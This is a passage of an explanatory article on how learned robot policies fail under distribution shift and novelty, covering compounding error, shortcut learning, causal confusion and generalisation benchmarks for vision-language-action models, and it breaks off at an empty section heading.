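# How robots cope with situations they were not trained for: distribution shift and novelty in unstructured environments

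## What distribution shift and novelty mean for a robot

Many robots now learn their behaviour from data, which comes from recorded examples of a task or from the robot's own practice. The learned behaviour works best in situations that resemble the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot meets in use and those in the data it learned from. Novelty is a change in the world, such as a new kind of object or a new physical rule, that breaks an assumption of the robot or its designers. Researchers use both terms loosely, and their meanings overlap.

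A robot that learned to clear tables in ten kitchens may have to work in an eleventh. The new kitchen also has a table, plates and a sink, but the lamp gives a warmer light, one cupboard door opens from the other side, and the floor is wet from mopping. These changes can disrupt the robot's work in different ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

### How a robot learns to act

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\pi(u \mid x)$, the probability of choosing action $u$ in state $x$. For the kitchen robot, the input is mostly camera images and joint angles, and the output is a movement of the arm or the wheels. The policy runs in a loop because each movement changes the scene and therefore the next image.

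Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot through the job many times. Engineers then adjust a neural network until its actions are close to the person's, by a measure they choose. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a reward, a number that might go up by one for every plate that reaches the sink unbroken. It needs no demonstrator but often needs a great many attempts, so engineers like to run them in simulation.

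A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "clear the table", into robot movements. It draws on what networks have learned from pictures and text, and uses robot data to learn how to move. The robot data is still needed because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a robot can recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it.

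A policy is trained on a limited set of situations, whatever the method. The training distribution is the range of situations in the data and how often each one occurs. Frequency matters because a policy may have trained on few examples of a situation within that range, such as a glass table that appeared in only one kitchen out of ten. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is very unlikely under the training distribution.

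### Inputs, right responses and dynamics

Write $x$ for what the robot senses and $y$ for the right response to it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, treat the training data as samples from one joint distribution and the situations met in use as samples from another. A distribution shift occurs whenever

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x, y).$$

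We train a policy $f$ to have a low average error in the ten kitchens, $\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[\ell(y, f(x))]$, where $\ell$ measures the error of doing $f(x)$ when $y$ was right. The owner of the eleventh kitchen cares about the average error under $P_{\text{test}}$, which can be high even when the average under $P_{\text{train}}$ is low.

The joint distribution splits into two factors, $P(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either can change. When only the inputs change, researchers speak of covariate shift:

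$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

The warm lamp is a case of this, because it changes how the plate looks but not the right way to pick it up. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

When the right response to the same input changes, the name is concept shift:

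$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

The cupboard door in the eleventh kitchen looks like the old ones, but the robot has to pull the opposite edge. A sharper camera would not help if the hinges are hidden. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for robot arms in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They call a change visual if it alters the initial images and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. Some of their behavioural changes don't show in the image, such as when an object is heavier, more slippery or more fragile than it looks. Other changes are both visual and behavioural, such as when the table is lower or more cluttered.

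The wet floor changes neither the robot's cameras nor its goal. It changes what follows from an action. With $s$ for the state of the world, $a$ for the action and $s'$ for the next state, a dynamics shift is

$$p_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, a) \neq p_{\text{test}}(s' \mid s, a).$$

The same command to the wheels now produces a longer slide. Researchers often create such shifts in simulation. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026), for instance, describes tests on simulated walking bodies with altered gravity, friction, or limb and torso sizes. A dynamics shift tends to cause the other two kinds of shift as well. If the floor looks dry, the right response to the same view is now to brake sooner, which is concept shift. If the robot skids, its camera ends up at angles that the data never covered, which is covariate shift.

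This tangle is a reason to ask exactly which changes a robot has been tested on. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate five parts of the interaction that can change: the starting situation, how the state of the world becomes an observation, how hardware and software carry out the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. They argue that strong performance under a change in one part does not establish strong performance under changes in the others. For example, showing that a robot works under ten kinds of lamp does not show that it works on a wet floor. They also separate changes that happen between training and use from changes that happen while the robot is working. The floor of the eleventh kitchen may be wet when the robot starts, or someone may mop it halfway through the job.

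Some shifts do not show in the robot's observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left in seven runs out of ten, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left in only three runs out of ten, but someone has also mirrored the camera, so the image still shows "left" in seven. Comparing the new images with the old ones reveals no difference, and the change may be noticed only once the robot moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

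### Where shift shades into novelty

A designer could have listed all the changes so far (light, hinges and friction) in advance, but novelty is harder to list. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, counts a situation as novel if it violates an assumption in an agent's model of the outside world, whether or not anyone stated it. These assumptions can also be about how other agents behave. Suppose the eleventh kitchen has a second robot, which lays the table for the next meal while the first one clears it. This breaks the unstated assumption, true in the first ten kitchens, that a plate stays off the table once the robot has removed it.

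The border is blurred, partly because novelty comes in degrees. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) has the example of a software agent whose world model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km. A missile then flies 51 km. Strictly, that breaks an assumption, but it probably makes no difference to what the agent should do. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, who also sort novelties into formal types, build the matter of degree into their definition. A world state $w'$ is novel if

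$$\min_{w \in E} D(w, w') > \delta,$$

where $E$ is the set of states experienced so far, $D$ measures how dissimilar two states are for the task at hand, and $\delta$ is a threshold. Somebody has to choose both $D$ and $\delta$. With a low enough threshold, the warm lamp is a novelty too.

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) treats novelty as specific to an agent, so an object can be new to one and familiar to another. If a second robot had worked in one of the ten kitchens, it would not be novel in the eleventh. The paper also distinguishes novelty from surprise, which is the appearance of something improbable in its context. A dinner plate in the washing machine is surprising but not novel to a robot that has handled hundreds of plates.

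The blur also has a mathematical side. A common measure of concept shift takes the right responses in the old and new settings, $f_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{test}}(x)$, and averages the difference $|f_{\text{train}}(x) - f_{\text{test}}(x)|$ over the inputs of the new setting. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure fails when some new inputs lie wholly outside the range of the old ones. Data from the ten kitchens don't determine the right response to an object that none of them contained, so the average can take any value and nobody can estimate it. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbours, and comparing the right responses across each pair. This gives a definite number, but it depends on the chosen measure of closeness, and for a truly new kind of object, closeness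 between images may have little to do with how the object behaves.

In practice, the important distinction is between variation that somebody anticipated, and could therefore include in the training data or a test, and variation that nobody anticipated. No list can cover the second kind, because, as Boult and colleagues argue, any set of novelties that one can enumerate is by definition a closed world.

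### Unstructured environments

Factories deal with the problem by arranging the robot's surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues describe the production line as "designed to admit no surprises", with human supervisors who step in on the rare occasions when one occurs. A welding robot corrects its movements as it works, but its engineers foresaw the variation and designed the workspace along with the robot. An unstructured environment is one that nobody has arranged for the robot and whose layout, objects and conditions are not known in advance. Lack of structure is also a matter of degree. Kitchens have counters of roughly standard height, while a collapsed building has no such regularity. Still, Sinha and colleagues count every household as a shifted condition relative to the laboratory, if only because clothes, pots and pans differ from home to home.

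A middle course is to leave the environment as it is and restrict where and when the robot may work. Makers of self-driving cars and aircraft systems write down an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as weather, location and time of day. For the kitchen robot it might read "indoors, lights on, floor dry". Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on detecting runways from the air, describe a difficulty with this approach in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the conditions, because a model can learn from examples instead. An operational design domain is therefore hardest to write for the systems that most need one.

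### Why the whole robot matters

Machine-learning researchers usually measure how far a model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should instead ask whether the robot as a whole stays competent, because a learned model is one component among many and its errors matter through what the robot then does. If their delivery drone fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away, probably nothing happens, but it may crash if it misses a nearby tree. In the kitchen, the robot can mistake a bowl for a plate and still carry it safely to the sink, but if it misjudges the edge of the counter by two centimetres, a glass ends up on the floor.

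The argument gains support from evidence that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested monitors for image models and found that very good scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They concluded that monitors should be judged by how well they catch wrong predictions. Sinha and colleagues add that a model can go wrong even when $P_{\text{test}} = P_{\text{train}}$, on rare inputs that the finite training data barely covered.

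Boult and colleagues showed the same thing about physics in a simulation. Their controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, and it chooses each push by predicting the result. When they changed gravity without correcting the controller's predictions, it balanced the pole as well as before over a reasonable range of values. A steady sideways force on the cart did lower its performance, because that force changes which way the controller should push. A change can therefore make every prediction slightly wrong without doing harm, as long as the best action stays the same.

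A test on isolated inputs also leaves out time. Training usually shuffles images from many places, so errors caused by one odd lamp are scattered among thousands of good examples. In the eleventh kitchen, that lamp is in every frame, and the errors come one after another. The robot's actions also affect what it encounters next, so a small mistake can lead to a less familiar situation and then to a larger mistake. The robot can also use this influence to its advantage. Sinha and colleagues suggest, for example, that a drone could avoid aggressive manoeuvres in conditions where it has little data.

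The system-level view requires some idea of the consequences of each error, which is much harder to get than an accuracy score. Sinha and colleagues themselves consider provable safety guarantees virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because designers cannot identify everything in the environment that affects a learned component. Watching the whole robot also doesn't reveal which part went wrong. Gao, Gautam and colleagues note that when a gripper closes on nothing, the position estimate may be out of date, the grasp may be a bad choice, or the movement may have come too late. Telling these causes apart requires evidence from the separate components, so it is still necessary to test them one by one.

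### Tolerate, notice or adapt

Boult and colleagues name three problems that novelty poses: tolerating it, detecting it and adapting to it. Most remedies for distribution shift fall into the same three groups.

A robust robot does its job in an unfamiliar kitchen without treating it as special. Developers prepare it before deployment, usually by making the training data more varied, in the hope that new places will fall within the range of that data. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, therefore classifies these remedies as offline methods. Robustness requires no extra work during use, but it is limited by the variety in the training data.

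Detection means noticing that the policy has become unreliable. A runtime monitor watches the robot in operation and raises an alarm, and the robot then switches to a fallback, a simpler and trusted behaviour such as stopping. The robot needs a fallback because it always has to do something after the alarm, but the fallback can also be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues mention a drone that responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road. A monitor can also be so sensitive that it stops the robot at every unfamiliar plate, which prevents injuries but also keeps the robot from clearing the table.

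Adaptation changes the robot's behaviour in response to what it encounters. For example, after one failed pull on the cupboard door, the robot tries the other edge. Adaptation can happen within minutes, sometimes without any change to the network's parameters, or over months, as engineers retrain the policy on data from many homes. Of the three, it is the only one that can make the robot better at something its designers never thought of. But it requires the robot to make attempts, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can break something or put the robot in a position where its original plan no longer works. A wrong pull on a door wastes only a few seconds, but a robot that lifts a full jug as if it were empty may drop it.

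## Why learned robot policies fail outside their training data

A robot's own small mistakes can lead it into situations outside its training data, even in the ten kitchens where it learned. If it drifts a few centimetres from the demonstrator's usual path to the sink, its camera gets a view that is in none of the recordings, and its next action may take it further off. Researchers call this compounding error, a covariate shift that the robot itself causes. Gao and colleagues point out that a low error on recorded demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success in use.

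### How mistakes compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from a policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (failed). Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps.

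Until its first mistake, the robot has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the training data no longer tell us anything about how the robot will act. In the worst case it fails at that step and all later ones, which is $T-t+1$ steps. With $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the robot's policy and $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's,

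$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le J(\pi^*) + T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

If a robot has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step from a familiar state ($\epsilon = 0.01$) and the task has 100 steps ($T = 100$), the chance of an error-free run is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake would fail at about 37 of the 100 steps on average. The bound is 100, which is uninformative because the robot cannot fail at more than 100 steps. The quadratic growth is clearer with a lower error rate. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the same robot fails at about 0.5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 2 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of failed steps.

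Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The robot runs this policy, and an expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The engineers add these labeled states to the data, retrain the policy on everything collected so far, and repeat the process.

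To see why this helps, let $\epsilon$ now be the policy's chance of a mistake in the states that it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Compare a run in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest with a run in which the policy acts for one step more. The extra step adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step. It takes $T$ such changes to get from a run that is all expert to one that is all policy, so

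$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

With $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, the robot loses one step instead of 37. The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because its policy must do well in a wider range of states, which may make a 1% error rate harder to reach with the same network. $u$ is small only when the expert can recover from the robot's mistake. An expert can quickly correct a slightly off-centre grip on a plate, but can't recover from breaking a glass. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to $T^2\epsilon$.

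Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a platform game, a policy trained only on an expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the data contained no example of getting free.

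Engineers still use the idea, often in a form that requires less work from the expert. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes a navigation robot that also uses cameras mounted in its surroundings. The policy drives until the robot strays a set distance from the demonstrated path. A supervisor then steers the robot back, and only this return journey goes into the training data.

### Why continuous actions make it worse

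The $T^2\epsilon$ bound counts each action as right or wrong. That works for chess moves, but a robot arm never reproduces a demonstrated movement exactly, so every action would count as wrong. A more sensible measure is how far each action is from the demonstrator's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small distances can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

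They illustrate the difficulty with a system that has one number $x$ as its state, which we can read as the robot's distance from the right path:

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\,x_t + a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $\rho$ is a known number greater than 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, but the learner does not know which. If the demonstrator is always exactly on the path, $x$ is always zero and the recordings contain no clue about $\xi$. Near the path, a smooth policy amounts to $a_t = kx_t$ for some $k$, so each step multiplies the robot's error by $\rho + k$ or by $\rho - k$ in size. Whatever the choice of $k$, one of these is at least $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.1$, an error of 1 mm can grow to about 12 cm in 50 steps.

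This toy system drifts away by itself if the robot does nothing. More surprisingly, errors can also grow rapidly in stable systems, where disturbances die out both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of such tasks in which any simple, smooth policy learned from demonstrations alone can have an error in use that exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor proportional to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The robot's own attempts to correct itself cause the instability. In their simulation of one of these tasks, random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, and the error in use rose during training while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. For unstable systems the factor can be $2^T$, and no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs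 can avoid it. These are worst cases built for the proof, and errors may grow much less in a task such as clearing a table.

One common way to avoid the exponential growth is action chunking, in which the policy picks a short sequence of actions and the robot carries it out before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that in stable systems, with long enough chunks, the error in use stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The robot has to carry out the chunk, since predicting ten actions and using only the first does not help. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. However, the robot does not react to changes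 during a chunk, such as someone taking the plate away.

Unstable systems need different data. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to some of the expert's movements and record what the expert intended to do, so the data include examples of returning to the path. They proved that one round of such data is enough for smooth systems that the expert can stabilise, without consulting the expert repeatedly as DAgger does. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, were less affected than ordinary behaviour cloning.

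Policies that choose one action at a time still do badly on some current tests. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports an average success rate of 0.5% for plain behaviour cloning over 51 manipulation tasks. Five modified versions, which also chose one action at a time, reached 0.8% to 9.8%.

### Shortcuts in the data

A policy can also learn the wrong rule because it happens to fit the training data. Suppose a policy is trained on recordings from two kitchens. In one, the camera hung on the left and the robot always fetched plates. In the other, the camera hung on the right and the robot always fetched cups. The policy could fit all the recordings by using the camera angle and ignoring the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this reliance on features irrelevant to the task "shortcut learning".

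Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes drawn from many separately collected datasets. Each dataset had far less visual variety than ordinary image collections, mainly because it is hard to change the scene and the camera between recordings, and the datasets hardly overlapped. In simulation, the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three consistently picked up a drinks can instead, a task that appears only in another dataset.

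The mathematics for two sub-datasets of equal size is short. Let $u$ stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ for what does not, such as the camera angle. Assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each sub-dataset and that the two sub-datasets have no values of either in common. The strength of the link between $u$ and $v$ in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

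$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of $u$ and of $v$ in both sub-datasets. With one instruction and one camera angle in each, $C = 0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally common instructions and four equally common angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and the link falls to one third. It never reaches zero, because the angle still gives away which sub-dataset a recording came from. To remove the link altogether, the sub-datasets must share angles and instructions.

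Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm with $\pi_0$, a VLA already trained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second, then swapped the pairings. It succeeded in only 20% of the swapped cases and often went for the object that had been paired with that camera position in training. When they added recordings of a third object from both positions, the shortcut disappeared and success rose to 75%. Using software to generate the missing views of the original recordings raised success from 20% to 55% without any new demonstrations.

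More varied training data can also make policies generalize worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. Success on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero because the angle now identified the task exactly. Their results support varying one factor while holding others constant, but the real-robot experiment was small, and they did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection.

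Shortcuts persist in newer models. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor of $\pi_0$, on simulated tasks it had trained on. It succeeded 96.9% of the time with an instruction and 51.7% without one, because the scene usually showed which task to do. In the one group of tasks that all used the same scene, it succeeded only 10.2% of the time without an instruction. The researchers then gave it new but feasible instructions in the familiar scenes. It followed them 13.2% of the time and did the old training task 60.9% of the time. The format of the data may be part of the reason. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, so training offers much more variety in what the robot sees than in what people ask of it.

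A robot that reaches for the wrong object may still be able to handle the right one. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) describes a system that identifies the object an instruction refers to and guides an unchanged vision-language-action (VLA) model towards it. In rearranged scenes, this raised success on a real robot from 15% to 90%, which suggests that many of the failures came from choosing the wrong target rather than from lacking skill.

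### When more information makes an imitator worse

Some misleading clues come from the demonstrator's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings well, but when the policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing triggers the policy to start braking. Masking the dashboard gives the policy less information but improves its driving, because it then has to rely on the road and the pedestrians.

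The same thing happens when a policy receives a record of the recent past, which ought to help. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, which compared two otherwise identical imitators:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
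| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

An engineer who chose between the driving policies by their error on held-out demonstrations would have picked the worse driver. The likely reason is that people mostly keep doing what they are doing, so a demonstrator's last action predicts the next one well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that learn to repeat the previous action. This works in the recordings, where the previous action was the expert's, but in use the previous action is the robot's own, so the robot repeats its mistakes.

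De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to identify which inputs cause the expert's actions. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then compare the resulting policies by running them and measuring the reward, or by asking an expert about the states where they disagree most. In their tests, this required far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger did. But the method needs a scene described in separate parts that can be switched off individually, which a raw camera image does not provide.

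Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem or a form of the covariate shift caused by the robot's own actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the whole family of problems as "a standing hazard of imitation learning", whatever they are called. According to its review, each case has so far needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert during operation. It also analyses a case in which a network can match part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. Because this shortcut solves the imitation problem perfectly, no amount of data removes it.

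### Many rare events add up

More data can help when a policy fails because a situation was rare in training, but the improvement may be slow. Suppose that 1,000 different odd things can happen while a robot clears a table, such as a cat on the counter or a plate stuck to the tablecloth, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening per job. The chance that at least one happens during a job is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%, so a robot that does ten jobs a day will meet something odd about once a day.

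Real oddities are not all equally rare. Imagine four groups:

- 100 situations with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each
- 1,000 with a chance of 1 in 10,000
- 10,000 with a chance of 1 in 100,000
- 100,000 with a chance of 1 in a million

Each group contributes an average of 0.1 odd events per job. If these events occur independently, about 33% of jobs contain at least one. When $n$ ordinary jobs are recorded as training data, a situation that occurs in a job with probability $p$ is missing from the recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$. After 1,000 recorded jobs, the chance that the next job contains something the recordings lack is about 28%. It falls to about 20% after 10,000 jobs and about 12% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in recorded jobs removes roughly one group from the list, and the later increases require far more new recordings than the earlier ones.

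This calculation is optimistic because it assumes one example is enough to learn the right response. Training that minimises the average error gives little weight to rare cases, since a complete failure on something that happens once in 10,000 examples adds only 0.0001 to the average. The calculation also assumes the same oddities will keep occurring at the same rates, so it covers rare events in familiar places but not novelty.

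Engineers can stage rare events instead of waiting for them, for example by putting a stuck plate on the table a hundred times, but they have to know which events to stage. They can also collect data where the robot fails, as DAgger does, but this means letting the robot fail at least once. Pretraining on data from many places covers a wider range of unusual situations than data from one kitchen would.

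### A policy does not signal that it is guessing

A learned policy returns an action for any input of the right format, even an image of static. Training adjusts its outputs on the recorded examples. On other inputs, the output depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned, and the ordinary training objective doesn't train it to warn that an input is unfamiliar.

Some policies give a probability for each possible action, but the spread of those probabilities is an unreliable sign of whether a situation is unfamiliar. Imitation learning trains the spread to match the variety in the demonstrations. If half the demonstrators went round the left side of a chair and half went round the right, a good policy splits its probability evenly between the two, even when the situation is common in its training data. In an unfamiliar situation, a policy can put most of its probability on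 the wrong action.

Fang and colleagues recorded where $\pi_{0.5}$ tried to grasp in 50 trials. Without any instruction, the robot's grasps still centred on the object from the training task. With a new instruction, they were spread over both the requested object and the old one. Someone who compared all 50 trials might suspect a problem, but a single trial shows only a robot reaching for an object. Engineers who want a warning therefore have to add one, such as a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is.

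### Do these models merely interpolate?

A common explanation for all these failures, that neural networks only interpolate between their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate, depends on what "between" means. If the explanation is right, a larger model would only hide the problem.

For a single number it is clear. If the robot trained on cups weighing 100 to 400 grams, a cup of 250 grams lies between the examples and one of 900 grams does not. The usual extension to many numbers is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training points $x_i$:

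$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

By this definition, interpolation hardly ever happens with images. With 1,000 training examples and a new one from the same distribution, the new example has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range on any one measurement. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 measurements. If they varied independently, the chance that every one fell inside its range would be $(999/1001)^{10000}$, or about 2 in a billion, and even then the image could lie outside the hull. Real pixels are not independent, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that interpolation almost surely never happens in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions. A network that correctly recognises a new photograph of a familiar cup is therefore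 extrapolating, even though there has been no distribution shift.

The answer changes inside the network. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the last layer before the output, where a network has turned the raw image into features useful for its task. In that layer, most test examples lay inside the convex hull of the training examples. Even so, closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, and Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that typical networks do interpolate in this looser sense.

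Whether a situation lies within the range of the training data depends on how it is described. A shelf higher than any in the training kitchens is outside that range if the policy uses height above the floor, but the same reach may be familiar if the policy uses the distance between the gripper and the shelf. In *Methods for Generalization Under Distribution Shift*, Netanyahu (2025) uses this to rewrite some problems with values outside the training range as problems with new combinations of familiar parts, which is possible under certain mathematical conditions.

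However, new combinations of familiar conditions can still be difficult. In Xing and colleagues' experiment with the real arm, the policy had seen the camera positions and objects in training but not the pairings tested, and it failed four times out of five. Adding a third object to the training data fixed most of these failures, even though it added no new camera position and neither of the missing pairings. Knowing which features the policy relied on would have let us predict both results, whereas classifying the tests as interpolation would not.

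## How generalisation is tested

To test generalisation, researchers usually keep the task fixed, change one thing about the situation and compare the success rates. The kitchen robot might have to carry a plate to the sink, first under the lamp used in training and then under one with a warmer light. If it succeeds in 95 out of 100 trials under the old lamp and 60 out of 100 under the new one, the change of lamp probably caused the drop, because nothing else changed.

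Researchers commonly vary the camera position, the lighting, the objects, their layout, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Gao and colleagues class changes of wording as semantic, for example when "put carrot on plate" becomes "put the orange object on the plate". Changing some factors would also change the task. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) describes tests that varied the shape of objects in some tasks but not in battery insertion, because a different size would change how the insertion works. The evaluators also gave points for partial progress. Packing one of three objects earned 3 points out of 10 and packing two earned 6, although a plain success rate would count both as failures.

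### When high scores collapse

Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Many policies score above 95%, but the test is easier than it looks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved too slightly for a person to notice. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small network that receives the number of the task instead of the instruction, and it scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

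*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing seven factors one at a time. The table shows success rates in percent for three of the models: $\pi_0$, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the open model OpenVLA.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
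| Wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Only some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are small. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but they also moved it to as much as twice its original distance or up to 75 degrees around the scene. When the main camera was moved or turned, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with a second camera on the robot's wrist and 16.8% without it.

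The fairly small effect of rewording did not show that the models understood language. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, the models' success rate fell almost to zero, and they often fetched the original object instead.

Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ kept making nearly the same movements when the scene or the instruction changed. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle used to be. An instruction of random letters produced nearly the same movement as the real one. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, while $\pi_{0.5}$ sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with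 moved objects, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did, a difference that did not show in their scores on the original benchmark.

These drops show weak generalisation, but not whether researchers have also tuned their policies too closely to the original tests. Jiang and colleagues checked this with CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks. In training, the blocks on the table start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When the researchers drew new starting places from the training range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. The official score had therefore overstated the policy's skill even without a distribution shift.

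### Scores of newer models

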